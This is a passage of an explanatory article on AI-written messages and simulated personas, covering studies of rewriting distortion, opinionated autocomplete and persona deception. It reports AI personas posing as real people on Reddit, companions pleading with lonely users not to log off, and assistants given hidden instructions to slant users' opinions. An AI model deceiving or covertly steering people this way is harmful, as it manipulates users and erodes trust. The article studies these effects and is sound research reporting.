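# AI-written messages and simulated personas: manipulation, authenticity and safeguards

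## What AI-written messages and simulated personas are

AI-written messages are messages that a language model has corrected, reworded or composed for the person who sends them. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces writing in response to instructions. The best known is the one inside ChatGPT. Simulated personas are characters that a language model plays in conversation, with a name, traits and often a life story. An AI-written message comes from a real person who let the model supply some of the words, whereas the model supplies both the words and the speaker when it plays a persona.

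An apology is a good example of an AI-written message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to imagine that they had organised a neighbourhood event with help from a friend called John, and that the event was harshly criticised at a community meeting. John then texts them three or four sentences taking the blame. ChatGPT wrote the text, and some participants saw a line under it disclosing that AI had helped. People also send AI-written personal messages in real life. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes a "confession box" that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park, where passers-by confessed to using AI to write a breakup text and a letter for a girlfriend's grandmother's eightieth birthday.

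From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the team used dozens of accounts to measure whether the comments changed minds, and told nobody on the forum. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers later apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but maintained that the importance of the topic justified the study.

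In the scenario, the apology comes from a friend who may well be sorry. The trauma counsellor was invented, and so was the experience that made the counsellor's arguments credible.

### Writing on someone's behalf

What John did is usually called AI-mediated communication. The usual definition, from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), is communication between people in which software acts "on behalf of a communicator" by changing, adding to or writing that person's messages to help them get what they want from the exchange. The typical case at the time was a suggested reply in Gmail, but the definition doesn't depend on a particular technology, and researchers still use it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) applies it to feedback on students' work and to messages to parents, where the teacher also speaks for the school.

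Hancock and colleagues sort the cases along six dimensions. The friend's apology has a place on each:

| Dimension | What varies | The friend's apology |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How much the AI changes, from a spelling fix to a whole new message | The whole text |
| Media type | Text, audio or video | Text |
| Synchronicity | Whether the AI works during a live exchange | No; John can take his time |
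| Optimisation goal | The impression the AI aims for: attractive, trustworthy, funny, dominant | Sorry, and worth forgiving |
| Autonomy | How far the AI acts without the sender's supervision | Low; John decides whether to send it |
| Role orientation | Whether the AI serves the sender or the receiver | The sender |

A receiver-side tool would be one that tells the friend whether John is lying.

The phrase "on behalf of a communicator" limits what the definition covers. It includes a bot that lets a political candidate hold conversations with thousands of voters, because the bot represents the candidate, but excludes Siri and Alexa, which represent no other person. The Zurich accounts are harder to classify. Researchers read each comment before it was posted, so in a loose sense the model wrote on their behalf. But the comments did not appear under their names, and the people whose stories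 readers weighed did not exist. It makes more sense to treat these accounts as personas than to stretch the definition to include them.

### From correcting to sending

In practice, AI-written messages can mostly be classified by how much the AI contributes and how independently it acts. At the light end, a writing assistant corrects spelling and grammar but otherwise leaves the sender's sentences unchanged.

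Rewriting tools go further by changing how a message sounds after the sender has written it. In *From Text to Self*, Fu, Foell and colleagues (2024) had people run their real messages through AI tools for a week, with prompts such as "make it friendly", "make it assertive" or "express uncertainty", and collected 274 diary entries from 14 of them. Participants complained that the tools padded their messages and made them too emotional.

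When a model drafts a message, the sender supplies only the raw material, which can be as little as a single number. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had models write a paragraph of political opinion from one of three inputs: the writer's own full paragraph, the writer's bullet points, or a number from 0 to 100 for how far the writer agreed with a proposition. A model given only the number has to invent the reasons, and the writer's only part in the argument is to approve it.

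In the most automated cases, an agent replies on its own. *MERIDIAN* (2026) describes a virtual neighbourhood for a couple who live thirteen hours apart, with a box she could use to send him requests. Within a day of the box's design, an automated pipeline could answer for him while he slept. At first, its answers did not show how they were produced, and only some do now.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens from an opt-in panel, gives a rough idea of how much people rely on AI when they write. Among those who use AI to write, 45% had it reword particular sentences, 32% had it revise whole documents or messages, 22% had it write entire ones that they then edited and sent, and 14% had sent entire AI-written ones without editing. About four in ten respondents use AI to write, so the last group is about 6% of everyone polled.

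Estimates of how many people write with AI depend a good deal on the question asked. Röttger and colleagues put the worldwide figure at hundreds of millions. For the United States, the best recent numbers probably come from Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* (2026), which surveyed a representative sample of 1,144 adults in January 2026. It found that 44% had used AI to revise something they had written and 40% had used it to write a paragraph or more. For each task, 15% did it at least weekly. The Hawkeye Poll's *Americans’ Uses of Artificial Intelligence in the Digital Age* (2026), conducted in November 2025, found that 33% had used AI to rewrite documents in the past year.

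Those questions lump essays and work reports together with messages. When YouGov asked about writing "an email to someone", only 20% of respondents said they had used AI to do it, and 52% said they would not consider it. Use is much higher among young people. In July 2025, AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* reported that about half of adults under 30 used AI to help write email. None of these polls separates personal messages from practical ones, so nobody knows how much personal correspondence is written with AI. On the public web, Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 randomly chosen pages.

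### How a model rewrites a text or plays a part

The same model can polish an email or play a trauma counsellor, depending on the text it receives. A language model generates writing a small piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it. For a rewrite, the model receives the draft and an instruction. If the user adds a few samples of their own writing, the model will continue in something like that style. For a persona, the operator writes a character description that gives her name, age, job, temperament and past experiences. This description stays in the model's input for the whole conversation, often hidden from the other party, and keeps the character's answers mostly consistent.

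Training also shapes the writing. Developers show people alternative answers, record which ones those people prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the preferences. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This helps the language model follow instructions such as "make it friendly", but it also pulls the writing towards what the raters tended to like, regardless of who signs the message. A developer who wants a closer imitation of one person can train the model further on that person's letters, posts or transcripts.

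Personas come in three kinds, which differ mainly in what the audience believes about them:

- An **invented persona** is one that somebody presents to an audience as a real person, though no such person exists. The Zurich counsellor is one. A character in an interactive novel isn't, because no reader takes her for a member of the public.
- A **companion** is a persona built for a continuing personal relationship with its user, as friend, partner or confidant. Users generally know that it is software.
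- A **replica** imitates a particular real person, living or dead: a chatbot that answers fans in a celebrity's manner, say, or one that a family makes from a late father's messages.

The kinds can overlap. A widow who talks every evening to a replica of her husband is also using a companion.

Counting personas is harder than counting emails. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 4% of US adults ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, whereas 14% of YouGov's panel had at some point used AI to "engage in conversation for companionship". A single long chat might count under YouGov's wording but not Pew's. These figures cover people who know they are talking to an AI, and surveys cannot reliably measure how often invented personas have fooled people.

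### Persuasion, deception, manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable influence. It defines persuasion as offering reasons that the other person can evaluate. A commenter on r/changemyview who cites crime statistics and explains why they undercut someone's view is persuading, even if the commenter is a machine, because the reader can check the statistics.

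Deception works by giving someone a false belief and letting them reason from it. For example, someone who wants the house clean might falsely tell their partner that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then acts rationally, given the lie. The Zurich counsellor persona worked the same way, because it is sensible to give weight to professional experience, but the persona had none.

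Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Deception is a special case, but manipulation doesn't require it. They imagine a bank that aims advertisements for high-interest loans at people it knows to be financially desperate, which would be manipulation even if the advertisements were entirely true.

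Philosophers disagree about the word "covertly" in this definition. Suppose an AI companion openly begs a lonely user not to log off, as some do, or something close to it. Susser and colleagues would call this only attempted manipulation, because it isn't hidden, and people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide. Other philosophers hold that an open guilt trip is still manipulation because it bypasses the person's judgement. The second view seems closer to the truth here, since recognising the plea does little to relieve the user's loneliness. A broader definition therefore suits personas better. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. Concealment usually makes it more effective but isn't required.

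Even so, Hancock and colleagues argue that where the line falls depends on the vulnerability of the parties, the intent and the consequences. People expect some strategic polish in a business negotiation but would resent it from a spouse.

### What "authentic" can mean

Whether John deceived his friend depends on what the friend took the apology to show. The word "authentic" is confusing here because it combines three separate questions.

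One kind of authenticity depends on who produced the words. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) call this authenticity of source in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, and several of the 19 professional writers they interviewed cared about it most. People are not consistent about it, however. Earlier research by Draxler and colleagues, cited in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, found that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

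Another question is whether the words express what the sender thinks and feels. Hwang and colleagues categorize this as "value", meaning consistency between a creator's inner states and outward expression. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) describes an "authenticity gap" that occurs when a text no longer reflects its author's identity or values.

Whether a message shows care or effort matters little when a novelist writes to strangers, but a great deal between friends. Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that people want effort from those close to them because it signals investment in the relationship. Khadpe and colleagues similarly argue that people assume a warm person finds it easy to apologise without help, so they see an unaided apology as stronger evidence of warmth than an assisted one. These judgements about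 effort and warmth probably account for much of the trust that senders lose when others learn they used AI.

A message can pass one of these tests and fail another. If John is truly sorry and asks ChatGPT to say so, the message expresses his regret in words he didn't write, and it is doubtful whether he took any trouble over it. A sulky "sorry" that he types himself under pressure comes from him but doesn't express anything he feels. Someone with dyslexia might spend an evening working on a letter to his partner with a chatbot. Although the chatbot wrote most of the sentences, the letter expresses what he means and took him more work than most people put into a note they write unaided. The pipeline in *MERIDIAN* could meet her request within twenty minutes, which would be useful to her but wouldn't show that he had given it any attention.

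Senders' judgments of whether an AI-written message reflects their views may not match the impression it gives readers. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers who preferred the model's paragraph to their own said in 52% of cases that they did so because it reflected their opinion better. But separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, got a different impression of the same writers from the AI-assisted text than from the writers' own.

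## How AI rewriting changes the way a sender comes across

People who read a message from a stranger guess from the wording alone how confident, well educated, friendly and even rich the writer is. When a model has supplied much of the wording, some of those guesses change. Researchers call the change a distortion if it goes in the same direction for many writers.

The most thorough measurements come from five studies that Röttger and colleagues ran in the United Kingdom between June 2025 and June 2026, with 2,939 writers and 19,889 readers.

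### One opinion, two paragraphs

In the main study, 1,501 adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions. For example, a participant named Ruth might draw the proposition that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. She rates her agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, say at 70. She then lists at least two reasons as bullet points and expands them into a paragraph of 100 words or more.

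The software randomly picks one of the three and passes it to an AI model, which writes its own version. If the model gets Ruth's full paragraph, it is told either to "improve" it or to "rewrite" it at the same length. Ruth edits the result until she feels it reflects her opinion, and then picks the paragraph she would rather use to explain her view to someone.

Another 10,017 people rated ten paragraphs each, without being told that AI might have helped write any of them. They answered 29 questions about the opinion, the quality of the writing, and the writer's personality, emotions and background. Since both paragraphs come from Ruth, differences between people who use AI and people who don't cannot explain a gap in the ratings. The main analysis leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred her own paragraph, because she would presumably not have sent the other one.

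### What readers inferred about the writers

Twenty of the questions used a scale from 0 to 100, and for these the researchers report an "average marginal effect". They use a statistical model to predict each rating twice, once as if the paragraph were the writer's own and once as if it were AI-assisted, then average the differences between the two predictions. Subtracting one average rating from the other would come close, but the model also accounts for the limits of the scale, since a writer already at 95 has little room to rise.

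By this measure, AI assistance made writers seem about 7 points more confident and 4 to 5 points more extreme. Their paragraphs seemed clearer (+9), more relevant (+8) and more informative (+23). Readers also found the writers friendlier, more hopeful and more optimistic, and a little less angry and disgusted. Someone furious about hospital waiting lists would therefore tend to seem firmer in her opinion but calmer about it.

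For questions with categories, such as education, the results are odds ratios. AI assistance multiplied the odds that readers would place the writer in a higher education bracket by 5.3, place them in a higher income bracket by 4.4, and take them for a native English speaker by 4.1. A large odds ratio can correspond to a much smaller change in the share of readers. For example, if 80% of readers already took the writer for a native speaker, the odds would rise from 4 to 1 to about 16 to 1, or 94% of readers.

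Confidence ratings were also less spread out for the AI-assisted paragraphs, with a standard deviation of 20.5, compared with 24.1 for the writers' own. Ratings became more alike on 22 of the 29 questions. When ratings bunch together around a higher average, low ones tend to rise more than high ones. If readers rated Ruth's own paragraph near the bottom for confidence, she would probably gain more than the average 7 points, while a writer who already sounded sure of himself would stay closer to where he was.

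The researchers compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers reported about themselves on the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. The model would be correcting a false impression in Ruth's case if she is sure of her view but writes hesitantly.

Giving the model a full draft roughly halves the distortion. Averaged over the 20 scales, ratings shifted by 10.2 points when the model had only a number and by 9.8 when it had bullet points, so listing reasons helped surprisingly little. With a full draft, the shift was 5.9 points when the model was told to improve it and 4.5 when it was told to rewrite it.

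### Why writers let it through

Writers could edit the model's paragraph, but they did so only 23% of the time, and most edits were tiny. In 63% of cases they preferred it to the one they had already written themselves, so they weren't choosing it to save work.

Yet writers approved paragraphs that changed how they came across in ways they objected to. Asked to rate how acceptable various changes would be from 0 to 100, they gave 81 to seeming clearer and only 35 to seeming more extreme. They also disliked the idea of AI changing how readers perceived their emotions or background.

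In a second study, warnings about AI rewriting did not reliably change how often people edited or how often they preferred the AI version, so a lack of awareness may not explain the earlier writers' choices. The study put 669 new writers through the same procedure, and most had to click through a warning before editing and again before choosing. Some read that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and some read both.

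The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems right for ignorance of the general tendency, but Ruth can't tell from a general warning whether this particular paragraph overstates her view. She knows what she meant, so it is hard for her to read the text as a stranger would.

### Changing the model's output

A third study tried to reduce the distortion before the text reached the writer. It focused on how extreme writers seemed and used only bullet-point inputs, where that effect was strongest. Without any intervention, AI assistance made these writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

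The simple remedy was to add 113 words to the model's instructions, describing the problem, explaining that most writers dislike it, and telling the model not to change the writer's stance. The effect fell to 6.2 points, which is small enough to be chance.

The expensive remedy worked better. The researchers trained two reward models on the readers' ratings from the main study. From Ruth's bullet points, one predicted how strongly in favour readers would think her if she wrote the paragraph herself. The other made the same prediction for each of ten candidate paragraphs from the AI model. The system then compared how far each prediction lay from the neutral midpoint of 50:

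δ = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |Ruth's predicted stance − 50|

A positive δ means that the candidate would make Ruth look more extreme than her own text would. The system multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if it was positive and by 0.448 if it was negative, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. It then chose the candidate with the lowest score. If Ruth's own text would read as a 70, a candidate at 76 scores 6 × 0.688, or about 4.1, and a candidate at 62 scores 8 × 0.448, or about 3.6. The system picks the second, although it is further from 70.

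This selection cut the added extremity by more than half, to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own 49% of the time, down from 59%. The selected paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the usual gains in perceived confidence and clarity, and a sixth of the gain in apparent knowledge.

The researchers attribute this loss to correlations between readers' impressions. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find her more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and somewhat more knowledgeable (0.28). When the system selected against extremity, the impressions most closely tied to it fell the most. A paragraph that commits to a position is easier to follow and sounds more confident than one full of qualifications, so some of this trade-off is probably inherent in argument, and no reward model will remove it. The trade-off also gives developers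 an incentive to build less faithful assistants, because users like the more faithful ones less.

### Trust and persuasion

A shift of a few points on a rating scale may not matter if readers behave the same way afterwards. For the last two studies, the researchers sorted pairs of paragraphs from the main study by how far the AI version had moved readers' ratings, then kept the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least.

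In the trust game, 802 readers got 20 pence for each paragraph and decided how much of it to give the author. They knew that the author would receive three times what they gave and could choose how much to return, so giving more meant trusting the author more. In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers said how much they agreed with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it.

| | Extra money entrusted to AI-assisted writers | Extra shift in readers' opinion from AI-assisted text |
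|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.56p | 1.41 points |
| Low distortion | 0.58p | No detectable difference |
| High distortion | 2.49p | 2.87 points |

AI text persuaded better than the writer's own when it misrepresented the writer, but not when it left the writer's image nearly intact. Good writing alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage, since it should have made the more faithful AI text more persuasive too. A developer who removed the distortion would probably lose much of the persuasive power with it.

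This doesn't prove that a false picture of the writer caused the trust. The distortion score also counts gains in clarity and informativeness, so a pair could score high because the writer's own paragraph gave few reasons and the model's gave many. The researchers sorted existing pairs instead of varying distortion at random, so they can't tell whether a reader trusts Ruth because she seems a more impressive person or because the argument improved.

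### Other models and other kinds of message

All of these paragraphs came from models current in mid-2025: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. None was consistently worse than the others, which suggests a shared cause. The researchers suspect training on human preferences, since raters may like answers that seem informed, confident and upbeat.

Newer models still pull writing in a common direction. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style before and after. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%, words became longer and more varied, and the share of texts containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story, a school-leaver whose relationship has just ended writes "I'm absolutely broken",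 which GPT-5.4 changes to "I am absolutely broken". Telling the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by only about a third. It is reasonable to infer that the distortion of personality and background persists too, but the study measured only words and punctuation, not readers' impressions of the writers.

The findings also may not apply outside the British political setting. The writers were strangers to their readers and had nothing at stake. Someone writing to his sister would have more reason to edit, and she knows how he normally writes. Job applicants and tenants complaining to a landlord care about different impressions, and other languages may have other markers of class and education. Readers in these studies also had no reason to suspect AI, and knowing that a sender used it can reduce trust in the sender.

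### Losing a recognisable voice

Ruth's paragraph could also stop sounding like Ruth. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured this effect with software that identifies authors by their style. They trained it on texts by known writers, then tested it on other texts by the same people, before and after an AI model rewrote those texts for clarity and professionalism. They call the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, the Idiolect Erasure Rate (an idiolect is one person's habitual way of using language).

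One identification method used recurring sequences of letters and words. The other used LUAR, a neural network built to recognise authors, which assigns a text to the writer whose average style is closest.

| Type of writing | Accuracy by guessing | Letter and word sequences, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 2% | 81.0% → 42.5% | 81.5% → 15.0% |
| Workplace email | 5% | 93.8% → 65.1% | 71.3% → 18.8% |
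| News articles | 4% | 91.0% → 81.0% | 71.0% → 70.0% |

News is the exception because each journalist in the collection covered a fixed subject, and rewriting doesn't change the subject. In blogs and email, rewriting removed most of what LUAR could recognise, and more text didn't make up for the loss. Among 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify everyone, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50%.

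The main rewriting model was small, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash caused similar losses. Most of the loss remained even when the model was asked to keep the author's voice. Correcting only grammar and spelling caused a much smaller loss. On the blogs, the first method lost 5 points instead of 38.5.

Software is only a rough stand-in here for a human reader. A friend recognises Ruth by what she knows, what she jokes about and when she writes, and the software uses none of these. The authors note that anonymity is sometimes welcome, for example to a whistleblower. They also warn that heavily rewritten text may evade AI detectors, so that a recipient could not tell who wrote a message or that a model had helped. They call this combination "double erasure".

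Rewriting also makes it harder to infer a writer's traits from the text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict authors' age, gender, politics and personality from their texts, then ran them on versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro. Accuracy fell for every trait, and most for age group, where it dropped to barely above chance. The errors skewed towards classifying authors as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. These classifications may not match people's impressions, since human readers in Röttger and colleagues' study found AI-assisted writers friendlier.

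### When the meaning changes too

There is more dispute about whether rewriting also changes what a text claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed. They report that meaning shifted even when they asked the models to revise for grammar. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. A Claude Haiku model's grammar edit reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and gave the essay a new ending that was optimistic about the cars' advantages.

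That edit goes well beyond correcting grammar, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary proofreading often does this. In the main tests, the models also received an expert's comments on how to improve the essay, including its claims and evidence, which conflict with an instruction to fix only the grammar. When the researchers left the comments out, the measured shift from grammar edits fell to about a third of its size for two of the models. The instruction for "minimal" edits also asked for more than minimal changes, because it told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

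Sourati et al. and van Nuenen both conclude that rewriting largely keeps the content. They rely on similarity scores, which compare numerical summaries of two texts. These scores are good at detecting a change of subject but much worse at detecting that "perks" and "cons" have swapped places. A rewrite probably usually keeps the gist and occasionally alters a claim, which the sender has to read closely to catch.

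Whether a model makes a writer's opinions appear more neutral or more extreme depends on the task. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a model as they liked. Essays by those who used it heavily were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without it. Röttger and colleagues found that opinions became more extreme, but their models always received the writer's position or reasons. A model given an open question and no position may well default to balance. The heavy users also chose how much to use the model, and may have cared less about the question to begin with. Writing with a model can also change the writer's own opinion, which is different from misstating it.

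### The equal-footing defence

One objection to calling all this distortion is that readers were already biased. They mark down a sound argument in clumsy English, and they judge people by accent, even in print. If AI assistance makes a nurse who learned English at thirty sound as capable as she is, it has removed an unfair disadvantage. Röttger and colleagues' results give this some support. With AI assistance, ratings of writers' confidence rose and became more similar, which should help hesitant writers most, and readers more often took assisted writers for native speakers. They also cite Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who found that algorithmic writing help on jobseekers' résumés increased hiring. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that weaker cues to identity can protect people from discrimination.

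Röttger and colleagues give two answers. The first is that access to AI and use of it are unequal, so the advantage may go to people who already have many. This effect depends on who adopts the tools, and it should weaken as cheap models spread. The second is that polished writing loses its value as evidence once anyone can produce it, and readers who relied on it will look for other evidence.

Hiring offers the best evidence for that second answer. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a clearly tailored proposal helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, and it predicted who would finish the job successfully. Afterward, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. In a simulation of the older market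 without any written signal, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter tool with data from the same platform. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to applicants' work histories. This shift disadvantages newcomers, who have no work history to show and may be the people the tool was meant to help.

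The simulation weakens the defence less than it seems to. It assumes that more able workers find it easier to write a good application, and ability is estimated partly from the effort they put in. An excellent programmer who struggles with English would probably be rated as a weak one, so the model barely represents the people the equal-footing argument is about. The overall economic loss was also small, around 1%.

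Whether AI rewriting is fair to the reader depends largely on what the reader is trying to learn. A landlord reading a complaint about a broken boiler needs to know about the boiler and has no claim to know that the tenant's English is poor. But an employer hiring a copywriter or a teacher marking an essay is using the prose to judge the writer, so a model's prose misleads them. The tools also do more than the defence justifies. Besides removing errors that bring unfair penalties, they make the nurse sound more extreme than she is, which most writers said they didn't want. Correcting only the grammar would keep more of her own voice, but none of these experiments tested whether it would stop readers from marking her down.

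## How writing assistants influence writers and conversations

Autocomplete suggests words while the writer is still deciding what to say, whereas rewriting tools start from text a person has already written. In Gmail or Outlook, a few suggested words appear after the cursor when the writer pauses, and pressing a key adds them to the message. If those words favour one side of a question, the message will probably lean that way too. Experiments since 2023 show that the writer's own opinion can then shift in the same direction.

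### An assistant with a hidden opinion

Most of this research builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to answer a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing. For half of these writers, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, and for the rest, to explain why it is bad.

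At first this instruction was too weak. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions supported the writer's view. The researchers fixed this by inserting a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

Separate judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of writers who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each assistant shifted the text by about 0.5 standard deviations but survey answers by only about 0.2, so writers evidently didn't come to believe everything in their posts.

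Few of them noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted a writer's own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

### Replication, and warnings that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues repeated the test on more divisive subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words supporting it. Their opinions ended up almost half a point more favourable to standardised testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone.

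The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could track how each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the model completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

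Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it straight afterwards. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Röttger and colleagues' warnings about distortion also had no reliable effect on writers.

Warnings do work in some other settings. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less after they heard it was politically biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people making medical decisions followed fewer wrong recommendations when a message stressed the risk of error. In both cases, people received advice or an argument from outside and could discount it. A writer who accepts a suggestion uses it to say something of her own, which may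 make it harder to discount.

Very short suggestions may influence writers less. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which longer suggestions influenced opinions more. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) summarises work by Baumler and Daumé III, who found that people's stories kept their gender stereotypes even when the model suggested single words that went against them. Nobody knows how long the shifts in opinion last, because the autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after the writing.

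### Why the opinion follows the text

One explanation is that the suggestions persuade people in the ordinary way, because some of them contain good arguments. To test this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a third group a list of the assistant's arguments to read before they wrote. The list moved opinions less than autocomplete did, so persuasion can't easily account for the whole effect. However, people may have skimmed the list, whereas autocomplete shows them each argument as they search for something to say.

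People adopt a writing assistant's view in their text partly to save effort. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to +1 (good), and the assistants moved the average by 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But saving effort alone does not explain why people would repeat the assistant's view in a later survey.

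Psychologists have two theories of why people change their beliefs to match what they have written. Under cognitive dissonance theory, people find a mismatch between the two uncomfortable, so they adjust the belief. Under self-perception theory, people without a firm view infer one from their own behaviour, as in "I wrote that testing is fair, so I must think so." Both theories seem to predict little change in people who reject the suggestions, but Dolan reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words.

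That finding is less damaging to these theories than it looks, because suggestions also change what people write in their own words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about 4 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. For text that writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association arises because the model continues whatever the writer has started, so a person already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. But the experiment assigned assistants at random, and writers with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

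The researchers also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. One complained that suggestions interrupted their thinking: "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control because they could reject any sentence, although they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

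These accounts fit another theory, biased scanning, in which one side's arguments come to mind more easily and people don't consider the other side's. A participant with the critical assistant said, "I started thinking less about the pros." This is probably the best single explanation of the evidence so far. It allows for views to shift even in people who accept none of the assistant's suggestions. It also suggests that warnings fail because telling people an assistant is biased doesn't give them the arguments it left out. Williams-Ceci cautions that the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between the theories, and more than one may be true.

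Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the idea started with him. This should protect his opinion better than his text, because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also wrote their own paragraph first and still mostly preferred the model's.

### Who could exploit it

A company that sells a writing assistant could easily plant a bias in it. Jakesch and colleagues needed only two short instructions, which no user saw. An advertiser could pay for suggestions that mention its product favourably, and a government could press a vendor to favour its policies. Naaman told Science News that swinging an election would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. But the shift would have to last until election day and change votes, and neither experiment tested whether it does.

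There is better evidence for unintended bias. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Models from all five families they tested shifted the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts in one collection more favourable to every subject except atheism. The subjects included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the shift may reflect a more positive tone overall rather than political bias. LinkedIn offered its users a tool for improving posts for more than two years, then withdrew it.

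The same researchers documented a bias caused by a platform's own design choice. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which asks its AI model, Grok, for background. The researchers used X's published instructions to have Grok explain posts about abortion. Grok's background supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline from X. This shows that a single line in a platform's instructions can tilt what a model writes about a political issue. It doesn't show that X wanted the bias, and the button helps readers rather than writers.

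### From one writer to a network

A slight bias could matter more when many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with an equation in which everyone holds an opinion x between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and what they read from others:

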